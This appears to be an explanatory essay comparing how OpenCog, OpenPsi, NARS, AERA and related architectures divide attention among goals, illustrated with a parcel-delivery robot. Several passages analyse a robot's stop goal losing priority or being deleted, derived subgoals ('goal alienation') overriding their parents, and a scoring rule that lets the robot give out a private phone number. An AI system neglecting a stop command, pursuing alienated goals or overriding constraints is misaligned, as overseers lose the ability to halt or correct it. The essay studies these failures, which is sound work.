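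The new code is in iCog Labs' *metta-attention*, a project to rewrite ECAN in MeTTa that was under way by March 2025. By June 2026, iCog Labs had code that ran on PeTTa, one of the programs that execute MeTTa. The project includes tests of individual parts, such as the one that creates Hebbian links, and an experiment using data from WordNet and ConceptNet, two large databases of words and everyday concepts. The documentation explains how to run the experiment but gives no results. In March 2026, Hyperon's forum listed ECAN as one of the system's components.

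ECAN in Hyperon is working code, but no one has published measurements of how well it divides attention between an agent's goals. The most visible Hyperon agent so far is OmegaClaw, which Goertzel describes in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* as the first that the average person can easily chat with. OmegaClaw uses Hyperon's store of Atoms as its long-term and working memory. An agent can use that store without ECAN, so this alone doesn't show that a currency directs OmegaClaw's attention.

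## How do goals pay for their subgoals?

ECAN spreads currency along links that record which Atoms were important together in the past, so the robot has no direct way to spend the delivery goal's 60 units on the steps that would get parcel 17 to its recipient. CogPrime, a design for a complete artificial mind built on OpenCog, adds a direct way, which Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2013) describe in detail in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2*. *OpenCog Hyperon* lists CogPrime as the new system's historical default model of cognition.

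### Where CogPrime's goals come from

A CogPrime agent has a fixed set of *demands*, quantities that ordinary program code measures as the agent runs. Each demand has a target range and a top-level goal, which the book calls an "ubergoal". If the target range for the parcel robot's battery charge is 40% to 100%, its charging goal has no STI while the charge is in that range. Once the charge drops below 40%, the system gives the goal STI. The designer can keep the goal's LTI at the maximum at all times so that the forgetting process never deletes it.

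This arrangement would help the stop goal, which ended up with about 3 units under ECAN's wages and rent because the robot rarely needed it. In CogPrime, top-level goals don't have to earn their currency. Program code monitors the stop button, so the stop goal can have no currency for months and then receive a large sum, set by the designer, as soon as someone presses the button.

A designer can also represent one demand with several top-level goals, each averaging it over a different period. For example, "deliver parcels promptly this hour" and "deliver parcels promptly this month" measure the same thing, but only the monthly goal gives the robot a reason to spend an afternoon mapping the building.

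The robot's knowledge of how to achieve its goals consists of rules of the form

$$\text{Context} \wedge \text{Procedure} \rightarrow \text{Goal}$$

One rule might be that if the robot is in the lobby and enters the door code, the door opens. The rule might have a truth value of ⟨0.9, 0.8⟩, where 0.9 is the estimated probability that the door opens and 0.8 indicates how much evidence supports that estimate. The robot can get these numbers from its own experience or by analogy with a similar door.

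The inference system PLN creates subgoals by looking for conditions that make an existing goal more likely to come true. In one of the book's examples, an agent with a top-level goal of experiencing novelty learns that it usually does so when Bob gives it a picture, so "Bob gives me a picture" becomes a subgoal. The system can also merge goals. Goertzel's *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting*, a paper on OpenCog's predecessor Novamente, describes a process that "blends" existing goals into new ones. The parcel robot might blend two deliveries to neighbouring rooms into the single goal of taking both parcels to the fourth floor.

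### Promises and payments

A goal funds a subgoal through a *request for service* (RFS), which is a promise of STI. If goal A issues a request worth $x$ units to subgoal B, two rules apply:

- B may redeem the request when it judges this appropriate, by asking A to transfer $x$ units.
- A may withdraw the request at any time.

(Atoms don't make these decisions themselves. Goertzel and colleagues explain that when an Atom "issues" a request, a MindAgent working on that Atom does so.)

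A goal may fund a subgoal only if the system judges that achieving the subgoal leads to achieving the goal. Subgoals can issue requests to their own subgoals, but all requests ultimately come from top-level goals. An Atom's *promise* is the total value of the requests it holds, and measures how important the Atom is to the agent's goals.

Suppose the parcel goal has 60 units of STI and promises 20 for opening the lobby door and 10 for finding a lift. The door subgoal passes its promise to a procedure with three steps. Running a procedure costs currency, so each step redeems some of the promise when it runs.

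| Event | Cost | Promise left for the door | Promise left for the lift | Parcel goal's STI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parcel goal makes both promises | 0 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| The robot recalls the door code | 6 | 14 | 10 | 54 |
| It types the code | 4 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| It pushes the door open | 5 | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| The procedure returns its unspent promise | 0 | 0 | 10 | 45 |
| The robot finds the lift and returns what is left | 8 | 0 | 0 | 37 |

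The robot has spent 23 of the 30 units promised. Those 23 units go to the part of the system that runs the procedures, so the total amount of currency hasn't changed. The door subgoal will get no more units from the parcel goal unless the robot needs to open the door again.

A goal can promise more currency than it has, though it can't pay out more. If the robot can reach the fourth floor by lift or by ramp, the parcel goal may promise all 60 of its units to each route. The first route to redeem its promise gets the currency, and the parcel goal withdraws the other promise. Creating more subgoals therefore doesn't give the parcel goal more to spend, and the stop goal's 10 units buy as much as before.

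But promises also affect which goals the robot works on. A MindAgent chooses goals by combining their promise with their *feasibility*, an estimate of how likely the robot is to achieve a goal to a given degree with a given effort. For example, 23 units might give the robot a 90% chance of handing over the parcel, while 12 units might give it a 95% chance of leaving the parcel at reception, which achieves only half of the goal. Goertzel and colleagues don't give a formula for combining promise and feasibility, but suggest starting with simple heuristics.

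If the MindAgent chose subgoals only in proportion to the currency promised to them, the stop goal could lose attention even though its currency is safe. With 60 units promised to the lift route and 10 to "cut power to the wheels", the stop goal's subgoal would be chosen 14% of the time. Promising another 60 to the ramp would reduce this to 8%. The designer can avoid this by counting alternative routes as one.

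After choosing a goal, the MindAgent chooses a procedure by weighing its cost against its chance of success. Goals with more currency can afford more expensive procedures. Choosing a procedure requires fast predictions of how the world will respond, and Goertzel and colleagues expect that inference will rarely be quick enough. The chosen procedures go into a pool, and another component runs the ones that won't interfere with each other. For example, the robot can ask a colleague to hold the lift while it drives there.

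### Shared subgoals, broken promises and credit

If the nearest charger is also on the fourth floor, finding the lift serves both delivery and charging. The parcel goal might promise 10 units for it and the charging goal 6, for a total of 16. The higher total makes the robot more likely to work on the subgoal, which is sensible because one success helps with both goals. But finding the lift costs only 8 units, and the book has no rule for splitting that cost. If the goals paid in proportion to their promises, the parcel goal would pay 5 and the charging goal 3. If the subgoal redeems the parcel goal's promise first, the parcel goal pays all 8.

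Sharing also creates a dependency. When a goal can use a procedure that another goal has placed in the pool, it should register its interest. If the first goal then withdraws, the procedure may need to find money elsewhere. The text has the procedure ask the goal that withdrew, which is presumably a slip. If the sender cancels the parcel before the robot starts looking for the lift, the charging goal's 6 units won't cover the search's cost of 8, and the search stops unless the charging goal promises at least 2 more.

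A parent can also promise more than it can pay. If the parcel goal has only 20 units when it promises 20 for the door and 10 for the lift, opening the door costs 15 and leaves 5. The robot can't afford the 8 units for finding the lift, so it has opened the door for nothing. For subgoals that are all necessary, Goertzel and colleagues therefore attach a constraint to the requests, in this case

$$\text{door} + \text{lift} \le 20$$

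The two subgoals have to agree on how much each will redeem before either gets anything. If the cost estimates are right, the robot discovers before it touches the door that it needs 23 units.

The constraint can't guarantee payment, because the parent may also lose currency through ECAN's rent and spreading, which operate alongside requests. In the earlier example, spreading alone left the delivery goal with less than the 30 units it promised here. Goertzel and colleagues don't describe a way to reserve currency for promises, though a designer could add one.

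Even when every subgoal receives its payment, the payments don't show which subgoals caused the success. Suppose the robot always flashes its lamp before it presses the lift button, and the lift has come promptly on 18 of 20 trips. This record supports flashing the lamp as strongly as pressing the button. CogPrime forms subgoals by comparing how likely a goal is to be achieved with and without a condition, but the robot has no trips without the lamp to compare. If it leaves out the lamp on 10 trips and the lift comes promptly on 9, it has good evidence that the lamp is unnecessary.

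Goertzel and colleagues consider this credit assignment problem hard. They plan for the system to record what it did and which goals it achieved, then search the record for patterns. The quick, routine version of that search only strengthens Hebbian links, so it would link the lamp to the button and give the lamp currency for what the button did.

### When a subgoal takes over

A subgoal funded by several top-level goals may get more attention than any of them. If delivery promises 40 units for "get to the lift" and charging promises 25, the subgoal is promised 65 units, more than delivery's own 60. Goertzel and colleagues say that such a subgoal can come to act as a top-level goal without having been designated as one.

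This does little harm while the subgoal really serves its parents, but it becomes a problem when the robot forgets why it adopted the subgoal. The robot might learn to check the noticeboard in the lobby because the office posts room changes there. If the office later moves these notices online and the robot has forgotten why it checks the board, it keeps funding a subgoal that no longer helps with deliveries. Goertzel and colleagues call this "obviously very bad". To prevent it, they propose that the system spend a lot of attention on keeping its beliefs about subgoals correct and up to date. This attention comes out of the same limited budget.

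Conversely, if some top-level goals prove easier to achieve than others, the system may stop pursuing the difficult ones, which are then starved of resources.

In the early stages, CogPrime agents can't change their top-level goals. Goertzel and colleagues consider letting mature agents do so, perhaps by promoting subgoals that consistently attract many requests over a long time. They recognise that this rule isn't enough, because an obsolete subgoal can also attract requests for a long time, as with the noticeboard. They admit that the science of changing top-level goals "basically does not exist at the moment" and want mathematical models before anyone tries it with a capable agent.

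OpenCog's developers built only part of this design. On the project's tracker, ferrouswheel marked the underlying economy of wages, rent and importance as implemented, but *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012), an overview of the design, says the OpenCog code implemented it only partially. The 2013 book mentions prototypes of the component that decides how much effort to spend on evaluating a procedure, and explains that the code of the time stored contexts as part of an Atom's truth value. But its chapter on requests for service reports no implementation or test of them, so it provides no evidence of how often an agent's promises would fail or whether requests direct attention better than ordinary ECAN.

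### OpenPsi turns needs into urges

CogPrime's demands come from Psi, a theory of motivation by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner that Joscha Bach developed further. OpenPsi is the version for OpenCog. In Psi, a need outside its target range creates an *urge*, and CogPrime's top-level goals act as urges. Psi also has *modulators*, settings that affect how an agent pursues its goals but don't change the goals. One of them, the selection threshold, can give extra STI to whichever goals had the most in the previous cycle. If delivery was ahead then but now has 44 units to charging's 46, an extra 5 units put it back in the lead, and the robot keeps heading to the fourth floor. CLARION's bonus for the current goal has a similar effect.

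*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) adapts OpenPsi to agents that mainly talk. It replaces bodily needs with needs such as competence, reducing uncertainty, staying within legitimate bounds and nurturing the user. Its equations contain no currency, so goals don't pay subgoals, and urges work like priorities.

The architecture repeats a cycle of ten stages. Suppose the parcel robot uses it while minding the front desk, and a visitor arrives close to tears because she can't find the room for her interview.

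1. **Perception.** The robot records what she says, including signs of distress.
2. **Need estimation.** It finds that several needs are below target and calculates their urges.
3. **Modulation.** The needs and urges set six modulators. Arousal, for example, affects speed, and resolution level affects attention to detail.
4. **Feeling.** The robot labels its current state, in this case "concern".
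5. **Appraisal.** It interprets the situation under these settings and tags it as distress with missing information.
6. **Candidate generation.** It lists possible actions, such as giving directions or asking which interview she has come for.
7. **Selection.** It scores the actions and chooses one.
8. **Execution.** It carries out the action, and only at this point produces the words.
9. **Evaluation.** It compares the effect on its needs with what it expected, labels the outcome with an emotion such as relief, and learns from the difference.
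10. **Blending.** It moves part of the way from its old motivational state to the new one.

Mikeda and Goertzel place modulation before appraisal so that the agent can interpret the same remark differently depending on its state. They use "feelings" and "emotions" as names for parts of this process and don't claim that the agent experiences anything.

### Are needs regulated or maximised?

The urge for need $i$ is

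$$u_i = \omega_i\, \phi_i(t_i - n_i)$$

where $\omega_i$ is the need's importance, $t_i$ its target and $\phi_i$ a function that turns the gap into pressure, for instance an S-shaped curve. The paper calls $n_i$ a deficit, but the subtraction makes sense only if $n_i$ is the current level of satisfaction.

Mikeda and Goertzel say that the agent regulates its needs toward acceptable ranges rather than maximising them. Suppose the robot's target for certainty is 0.8, the importance of certainty is 1, and the pressure is $1/(1+e^{-10(x-0.3)})$ when certainty is $x$ below the target. While the robot doesn't know which interview the visitor means, its certainty is 0.3 and the urge is 0.88. Her answer raises certainty to 0.7, and the urge falls to 0.12. The robot then has little reason to ask another question, whereas a robot that maximised certainty might keep questioning her until she missed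 the interview.

Whether this works depends on details the equation doesn't specify. If the S-shaped curve is centred on a gap of zero, a need exactly at its target produces half the maximum urge. With any curve that rises with the gap, a need far above its target produces a weak urge or none, but nothing pushes it back down. An overly nurturing agent would lose interest in nurturing more but have no urge to nurture less. The equation also has a single target instead of a range.

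The score for choosing an action $a$ raises a further problem:

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_i w_i \Big(\prod_j C_{ij}(a)\Big)^{1/p_i} \prod_k \big(1 - D_{ik}(a)\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of goal $i$, each $C_{ij}$ is a consideration in favour of the action, $p_i$ is the number of these considerations, and each $D_{ik}$ is an objection. The equation contains no targets, so with fixed weights the agent maximises. A satisfied need stops driving the choice only if its weight falls along with its urge, and the paper doesn't specify how weights relate to urges.

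Each goal's considerations are combined using a geometric mean, so a low score on one pulls down the result even if another is high. Suppose competence has a weight of 0.6 and nurturing 0.4. For competence, if the robot guesses which interview the visitor means and gives directions, it scores 0.9 for speed but 0.1 for accuracy, while asking her scores 0.6 for both. For nurturing, giving directions scores 0.7 and asking scores 0.5.

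| Action | Competence, geometric mean | Total score | Total with ordinary averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess and give directions | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Ask which interview | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

With ordinary averages the robot would send her off on a guess. With geometric means it asks.

The objections work less well. Mikeda and Goertzel want strong objections, especially about legitimacy or safety, to act almost as a veto, but in the printed formula an objection reduces only the score for its own goal. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for competence, 0.3 for nurturing and 0.2 for legitimacy, and the visitor asks for the interviewer's private phone number. Giving the visitor the number scores 0.9 on competence and nurturing, and a full objection reduces legitimacy to zero, for a total of 0.72. Calling the interviewer on the visitor's behalf scores 0.6 on all three, for a total of 0.60,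 so the robot gives out the number. To create a veto, the designer would have to enter the objection under every goal or multiply the whole sum by a factor that a full objection reduces to zero.

The agent scores actions in both a fast way, which responds to the most pressing need, and a slow way, which considers all the goals. It blends the resulting preferences $\pi_f$ and $\pi_s$:

$$\pi(a) = \lambda\, \pi_f(a) + (1 - \lambda)\, \pi_s(a)$$

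The share $\lambda$ rises with urgency and arousal and falls when the situation is ambiguous or risky enough to need careful thought. If the visitor collapses, $\lambda$ might be 0.9, and the robot calls for help with little deliberation. If the visitor asks an unclear question about a booking, $\lambda$ might be 0.3.

MetaMo, a formal framework, places two *overgoals* above the ordinary goals. *Individuation* favours keeping a stable identity and respecting safety limits, while *transcendence* favours exploration and growth. Mikeda and Goertzel treat the tension between them as a feature of the design, since an agent would become rigid with only individuation and reckless with only transcendence. The framework also includes a condition meant to stop small disturbances from growing.

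The overgoals control how far the agent moves from its current state $x_t$ to the newly calculated state $x_t^*$:

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha_t)\, x_t + \alpha_t\, x_t^*, \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha_0 (1 - g_{\text{Ind}}) + \beta_0\, g_{\text{Trans}}$$

with $\alpha_t$ kept between 0 and 1. Take $\alpha_0 = 0.4$ and $\beta_0 = 0.3$, and suppose the new state calls for raising the robot's focus from 0.5 to 0.9. With individuation at 0.9 and transcendence at 0.1, $\alpha_t$ is 0.07 and focus rises only to 0.53. With individuation at 0.2 and transcendence at 0.8, $\alpha_t$ is 0.56 and focus rises to 0.72. The formula equates caution with slow change, which is not always the safer choice. A robot that has just learned that a corridor is full of smoke should change its state quickly.

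Mikeda and Goertzel report no experiment. They describe the paper as an "architectural synthesis with partial formalization" and not as a complete implemented system. Their evidence is two imagined conversations. In one, a meditation companion responds to a distressed student with empathy and then a breathing exercise. In the other, a research assistant narrows a broad request before searching the literature. Both responses are sensible, but the paper assigns no numbers to the needs, weights or candidate actions, so readers can't check whether the equations would produce these responses.

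## How does NARS share effort by priority, and what becomes of its derived goals?

Pei Wang's NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), which dates from the 1990s, uses priorities to divide processing among everything it is working on, including its goals. Like OpenPsi's urges, these priorities have no fixed total.

Wang assumes that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or resources. Its processor and memory are finite, it must respond in real time, and a new problem of any kind may arrive at any moment. The parcel robot can't go through everything it knows about the building before it picks a route, and some of what it knows, such as last month's door code, is out of date. NARS is "non-axiomatic" because it treats no belief as permanently true. According to Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, such a system can't keep working on every problem until it's solved. NARS stops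 working on a task when the task loses the competition for resources, however good its best solution is by then.

### Budgets and bags

In *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020), a task can be a goal, a question or a new piece of information, and each task has a *budget* of three numbers between 0 and 1. Priority determines how much processing the task currently gets relative to other tasks. Durability determines how slowly the priority decays. Quality reflects lasting features of the task, such as its simplicity, and sets a minimum for its priority.

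Over each period of fixed length, a task's priority $p$ falls to $p \times d$, where $d$ is its durability. Suppose the robot's delivery goal has a priority of 0.6 and a durability of 0.9, while charging has 0.3 and 0.99. If nothing renews either goal, after eight periods delivery falls to 0.26 and charging to 0.28, so charging has the higher priority. The stop goal has a priority of 0.1 and stays there if its quality is 1 and the designer sets the floor at a tenth of quality.

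NARS keeps competing tasks in a *bag*, a container with a fixed number of places, and draws them by lottery, with chances roughly proportional to priority. Wang and colleagues rejected a queue that always serves the highest priority first because low-priority tasks would often go unprocessed. The lottery gives those tasks an occasional turn, in which they may prove more useful than expected and gain priority.

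Updating every priority in every cycle would take too long, so NARS updates a task only when it returns the task to the bag after working on it:

$$p \leftarrow p \times d^{\,1/(pC)}$$

Here $C$ sets the length of the period. If $C$ is 10, a task with a priority of 0.6 comes up about six times per period, and each update applies a sixth of the period's decay. (The exponent in the design report is $-pC$, which would make priorities rise. The version above fits the report's explanation.)

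When a new task arrives and the bag is full, NARS removes the task with the lowest priority, which may well be the stop goal. The priority floor of 0.1 doesn't protect it if every other task is above 0.1. The design also measures a task's total budget as $d(p+q)/2$, where $d$ is durability, $p$ is priority and $q$ is quality. A stop goal with a durability of 0.99 scores 0.54, while the delivery goal scores 0.50 if its quality is 0.5. But removal depends on priority alone, so the stop goal would still be removed first.

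An urgent event can get attention quickly despite the lottery. NARS groups tasks and beliefs under *concepts*, such as "stop button". In each cycle it draws a concept, then a task and a belief within it. New information about a concept raises the concept's priority. If "stop button" has a priority of 0.1 and news of a press arrives with a priority of 0.9, the concept's priority rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. This resembles Simon's interrupt system, except that the news first has to get through a buffer, where it competes with other new input and expires if the system doesn't draw it in time.

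### What ten new goals do to an old one

Suppose ten visitors ask the robot for directions, and each request becomes a goal with a priority of 0.3. Because OpenCog's currency is conserved, the new goals' share must come either from all the old goals, in proportion to what each has, or entirely from the delivery goal.

| | Deliver | Charge | Stop | Each new goal | Total | Stop goal's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
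| Priorities before | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – | 1.0 | 10% |
| Priorities after | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 2.5% |
| Currency before | 60 | 30 | 10 | – | 100 | 10% |
| Currency after, all pay | 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 100 | 2.5% |
| Currency after, delivery pays | 10 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 10% |

A currency makes any loss visible and lets the designer choose which goals lose. With priorities, every old goal loses three quarters of its share but keeps the same number, so an operator would read "stop: 0.1" both before and after. *A General Theory of Intelligence* likewise explains that a task with the same priority can get very different amounts of processing, depending on how busy the system is.

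To restore the stop goal's 10% share, the operator would have to raise its priority to 0.43. With more than 27 new requests, the stop goal would get less than 10% even at the maximum priority of 1. If the bag has only twelve places, NARS deletes the stop goal when the tenth request arrives.

Goals that NARS derives dilute the old ones in the same way. A derived goal's priority combines the priorities of its parent and the belief that justifies it. If these are 0.6 and 0.9, the derived goal gets up to 0.54, and the parent keeps its 0.6. If the system derives the same goal again, it merges the two copies and raises the priority to 0.79, so the derived goal then gets more processing than its parent.

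### How much does the system want it?

Priority determines how much NARS thinks about a goal, but not whether NARS acts on it. That depends on a *desire-value*, which NARS attaches to every event it might bring about, such as entering the lift. The desire-value summarises the evidence that the event would contribute to what the system wants overall. If $w^+$ is the amount of evidence in favour and $w$ the total, it consists of a frequency $f$ and a confidence $c$:

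$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+1}$$

NARS combines these into an expectation, which is close to 0.5 when there is little evidence:

$$e = c\,(f - 0.5) + 0.5$$

When the robot derives the goal "enter the lift", it adds the new evidence to the desire-value of entering the lift before deciding whether to go there. *Goal and Operation*, a short account of this part of NARS, describes a separate decision rule that may then turn the event into a goal the system pursues. *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that without this step, the robot might act on a derived goal immediately and discover too late that the action had ruined a more important one.

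Suppose the robot pursues events with an expectation above 0.6, and the only charger is on the ground floor. Delivery provides 9 units of evidence for entering the lift. Charging provides 4 units against it, and another 4 when a new reading shows the battery is even lower.

| Evidence about entering the lift | For | Against | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
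| Delivery only | 9 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| With the first battery reading | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| With the second reading | 9 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.53 |

After the first reading the robot still takes the lift, but after the second it doesn't. It doesn't necessarily drive to the charger either. If delivery counts as strongly against going to the charger as it does in favour of the lift, the charger has 8 units for and 9 against, and its expectation is 0.47. Neither event passes the threshold, so the robot stays in the lobby with two strong goals until new evidence favours one of them. With a lower threshold it would act sooner, but on weaker evidence.

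NARS also lowers a goal's priority as the system makes progress, multiplying it by $1-h$, where $h$ is meant to be the extent to which the system has achieved the goal. Wang and colleagues define $h$ as the difference between how much the system desires the event and how much it believes the event has happened, which seems to be the wrong way round. If the robot's desire for parcel 17 to be delivered has an expectation of 0.95, and its belief that the parcel has been delivered has an expectation of 0.05, then $h$ is 0.9, and the goal loses nine tenths of its priority just when the robot should be working on it. Defining $h$ as one minus the difference would fit their description.

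### Avoiding an event, and tests with several goals

Desire-values do not specify how a system should represent something it wants to avoid. NARS researchers have often written "avoid a collision" as the goal "no collision". Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, shows that this can backfire. Suppose the parcel robot has noticed that there is usually no collision when it sounds its horn. The same is true of almost anything it does, but if "no collision" is an ordinary goal, sounding the horn looks like a way of achieving it, so the robot would sound its horn even in empty corridors.

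In Xu's example, a system has the goal of avoiding being hurt. Pressing a button while a light is on leads to hurt 70% of the time, but in general, pressing it is followed by no hurt 90% of the time. The system follows the stronger rule, so it presses the button even when the light is on.

Xu's solution is a separate category of *anti-goals*. An anti-goal counts as evidence against the avoided event and against actions that lead to it. It supports an action only if the system has learned that the action prevents the event, which requires that the event happens without the action but not with it.

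Xu tested these rules in four small simulations of 160 cycles each. For the first 80 cycles the system pressed a button at random, and after that it acted on what it had inferred. It learned to press when pressing brought food or prevented hurt, and to refrain when pressing caused hurt or prevented food, so the rules can produce all four kinds of behaviour. Xu reports no run under the old convention for comparison. Each run also had only one goal or anti-goal, so the tests don't show how NARS handles competition between goals.

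Other work from 2026 also addresses abilities other than dividing effort among goals. *DriftScript* (2026) presents a language for programming NARS agents. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) translates written reasoning problems into NARS's formal language and runs them on ONA, a version of NARS built for applications. Its benchmark includes only problems on which ONA's answer matched the expected one, and it scores those answers rather than choices between goals. NARS researchers have come closer to testing how goals compete by demonstrating a simulated car whose goals suddenly conflict. But one such scene can't show how much processing each goal gets, or how the shares change as goals accumulate.

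### Goals that outlive their reasons

NARS doesn't tie a derived goal to the goal it came from. The derived goal competes for processing like any other and can continue after the original goal is gone. Wang calls the result *goal alienation*. A goal that began as a means becomes an end in itself, and pursuing it may have little to do with the original one or may even prevent the system from achieving the original one.

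Suppose the robot notices that it delivers parcels faster when the lift is already on the ground floor, so it derives the goal of keeping the lift there and parks in the doorway between deliveries. The goal is useful at first, and the robot derives it again for each parcel. But other people need the lift too, and after a week of complaints, the building manager bans the robot from using it, so the robot can no longer make the fourth-floor deliveries that the derived goal was meant to speed up.

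In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang gives two reasons for not keeping the links to parent goals. First, when resources are insufficient, it would be very inefficient, and perhaps impossible, for a system to track every goal's origin and consider it whenever working on that goal. Second, a derived goal can remain valuable when its parent is no longer active. After the robot delivers today's last parcel, an empty lift would still help it reach a meeting room, and there will be more parcels tomorrow. With insufficient knowledge, the system can't reliably tell from the parent's state whether the derived goal is still worth pursuing.

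Alienated goals can defeat the goals they were derived from because the beliefs connecting them only summarise past experience. The robot's belief about the lift was true of the trips it had made, but that experience didn't include a week of complaints. Wang concludes that harmless original goals can't guarantee harmless behaviour, even if the system derives every other goal from them. He applies this conclusion to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and more generally to the idea that safety depends mainly on choosing the right "super goals". In the 2020 design, NARS has no super goal that could override the others, so the original goals compete with the goals derived from them.

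Wang accepts that goal alienation could be prevented by letting the system derive only goals it can prove consistent with the original ones, but he thinks this would produce an ordinary computer program, which does only what its users literally ask. He also sees alienation as the source of much that people value. Art, music and games may have begun as means to other ends, and many outstanding scientists and athletes enjoy their work for its own sake. He writes of alienation, "To ban it means to ban intelligence all together." He doesn't conclude that such systems must get out of control. Every alienated goal came from a parent goal and a belief, so people can influence it through the system's experience as well as its original goals.

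### Could the robot recheck its reasons?

This argument works against proving every goal consistent, but the robot could do something less demanding. It could keep the reasons for only its most consequential subgoals (those that use a lot of processing, last a long time or have effects that are hard to undo) and recheck them periodically. If it has 20 such subgoals and spends 5 cycles on each every 10,000 cycles, the checks take 1% of its processing.

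Wang and colleagues have NARS keep several versions of a desire, each with a different *evidential basis*, which is a record of the evidence behind that version. NARS uses these records partly to avoid reusing the same evidence, but a designer could also use them to find desires that rest on a cancelled request. Since NARS already stores some of the necessary information, the objection that keeping reasons takes too many resources is weaker than it first appears, at least for a small number of subgoals.

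Wang's point about orphaned goals is also compatible with rechecking. After delivering the parcel, the robot can check whether any current or expected goal still supports "keep the lift on the ground floor", and lower that goal's desire-value only if none does.

NARS has a crude check of this kind. A derived goal decays unless the system keeps deriving it, so a goal that no longer follows from anything tends to fade. But decay is slow, and the robot could block the lift for days before its goal fades. *A General Theory of Intelligence* also describes the system as penalising "deviating" goals, which requires some way of detecting the deviation.

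Rechecking wouldn't have prevented the ban, though. Until the manager intervened, the lift goal still had an active parent and the robot was still right that it made deliveries faster. But the robot didn't know that people would complain. Rechecking a goal against the beliefs that produced it can show that a reason no longer holds, but not that the reason was incomplete from the start. The check can also miss a subgoal that the robot wrongly classed as minor, an easy mistake with something as ordinary as waiting in a doorway.

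Wang is therefore right that a system with insufficient knowledge can't rule out goal alienation. But this doesn't show that reducing it would make the system much less intelligent, and he offers no measurements of how often derived goals come to conflict with their parent goals. It would be useful to run NARS with and without periodic checks in a changing world, and compare how well each version achieves its original goals.

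### Attention guided by goals, predictions and surprise

Helgi Helgason, Kristinn Thórisson and their colleagues share Wang's assumption about limited knowledge and resources, but they criticise NARS for concentrating on its current tasks and not watching for unexpected events. (The 2020 design goes some way towards answering this with a measure of "alertness", which rises when new information doesn't fit what the system knows.) Helgason, Thórisson and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Attention Mechanism for Embedded Intelligent Systems*, propose a mechanism with three parts that run in parallel:

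- The first turns each goal and prediction into an *attentional pattern*. If the robot's goal is to get parcel 17 to room 412, the pattern might match any information about parcel 17. Matching information becomes more salient, and the increase depends on the priority of the goal. If the robot predicts that the lift will arrive within a minute, information about the lift becomes more salient too.
- The second makes information more salient the less it resembles what the system has met before, whether or not it has any connection to a goal. This lets the robot notice smoke in a corridor even though none of its goals mention smoke.
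- The third looks for past goals similar to the current one and favours the processes that helped to achieve them, such as the route planner that got an earlier parcel to the fourth floor.

The system then runs the most active processes on the most salient information, provided that the processes can use it. For example, a route planner does not process a smoke detector reading, however salient.

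Novelty can make up for a weak match to a goal, and a strong match can make up for a lack of novelty. Suppose information gains 0.6 in salience if it matches the delivery goal and 0.1 if it matches the stop goal. The first time the operator presses the stop button, novelty might add another 0.6, so the press outranks news about a parcel. By the twentieth time, novelty might add only 0.1, and news about a parcel outranks the press. The robot would then respond worst to the stop command in the buildings where people use it most. A designer can prevent this by giving the stop goal a higher priority, so that the command doesn't need novelty to be salient.

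The third part also has to solve the credit assignment problem. Helgason and colleagues propose tracing a success back through the processes that led to it. This works within the system, where each process leaves a record of what it used. It doesn't show whether the lamp or the button brought the lift, because that part of the chain is outside the robot.

By 2014, Helgason and colleagues had not fully implemented the mechanism, although earlier systems had used the principles behind it. *General Attention Mechanism for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Helgason, 2013) evaluates the mechanism by analysis, using a self-driving car as an example, and discusses how it would fit into Soar, NARS and other architectures. Analysis can show that the design is coherent, but not that a robot using it would notice the smoke in time.

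One of those other architectures is AERA, which several of the same researchers built for a European project on machines that learn social skills by watching people. Like NARS, it shares resources among many small steps, and *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) names Wang's approach as by far the closest to it in goals and assumptions. But NARS is meant to capture features of human intelligence, while AERA is meant to control machines.

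AERA consists almost entirely of small executable models. Some predict what will happen, such as that the lift will come after someone presses the button, and others prescribe what to do to reach a goal. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) explain in *Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture* that goals and predictions also drive learning. The system builds models of whatever is relevant to them instead of searching for patterns in everything it observes. This is supposed to let it learn from a few examples in real time. People write an initial set of knowledge and learning code for each new domain.

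Under AERA's requirements, a system that suspends a task for something more urgent should resume it only if the task "is still desired". This is a limited version of the recheck discussed above. AERA also treats constraints as goals to avoid certain states, and these compete with its other goals, so a strong enough delivery goal could outweigh a constraint such as "don't block the lift". Designers who want a firm limit would have to put it among the system's operational boundaries, which are fixed.

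Nivel and colleagues tested a prototype in four sessions. It first tried out movements at random, then watched an interview, and finally took part as interviewee and as interviewer. They considered the preliminary results a strong indication that the architecture was sound. An interviewer has to listen, speak and keep track of the conversation at once, which is a harder test of real-time control than pressing a button for food. But those activities mostly serve the same purpose, whereas the robot has to deal with parcels, its battery and a stop command, which serve different purposes.

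## What happens when the parts of an agent earn and spend their own currency?

In CogPrime, currency starts with the top-level goals, which pay for subgoals through requests for service. In other designs, currency flows in the opposite direction. The agent's code pays a reward when the agent succeeds at something, and the rule or module that collects the reward has already paid the one that acted before it. No rule or module needs to represent the final goal, and each survives as long as it earns at least as much as it spends.

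(A rule "bids" when the program calculates a number for it, and it "goes broke" when its balance is too low for it to win.)

### Holland's bucket brigade

John Holland developed *classifier systems*, in which many if-then rules compete to act. Each rule has a *strength*, a number that indicates how useful it is to the system. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) addresses how to decide which earlier rules deserve credit for "setting the stage" for a later success. The parcel robot gets its reward after handing over a parcel, but it would not have reached the recipient without the rule that opened the lobby door.

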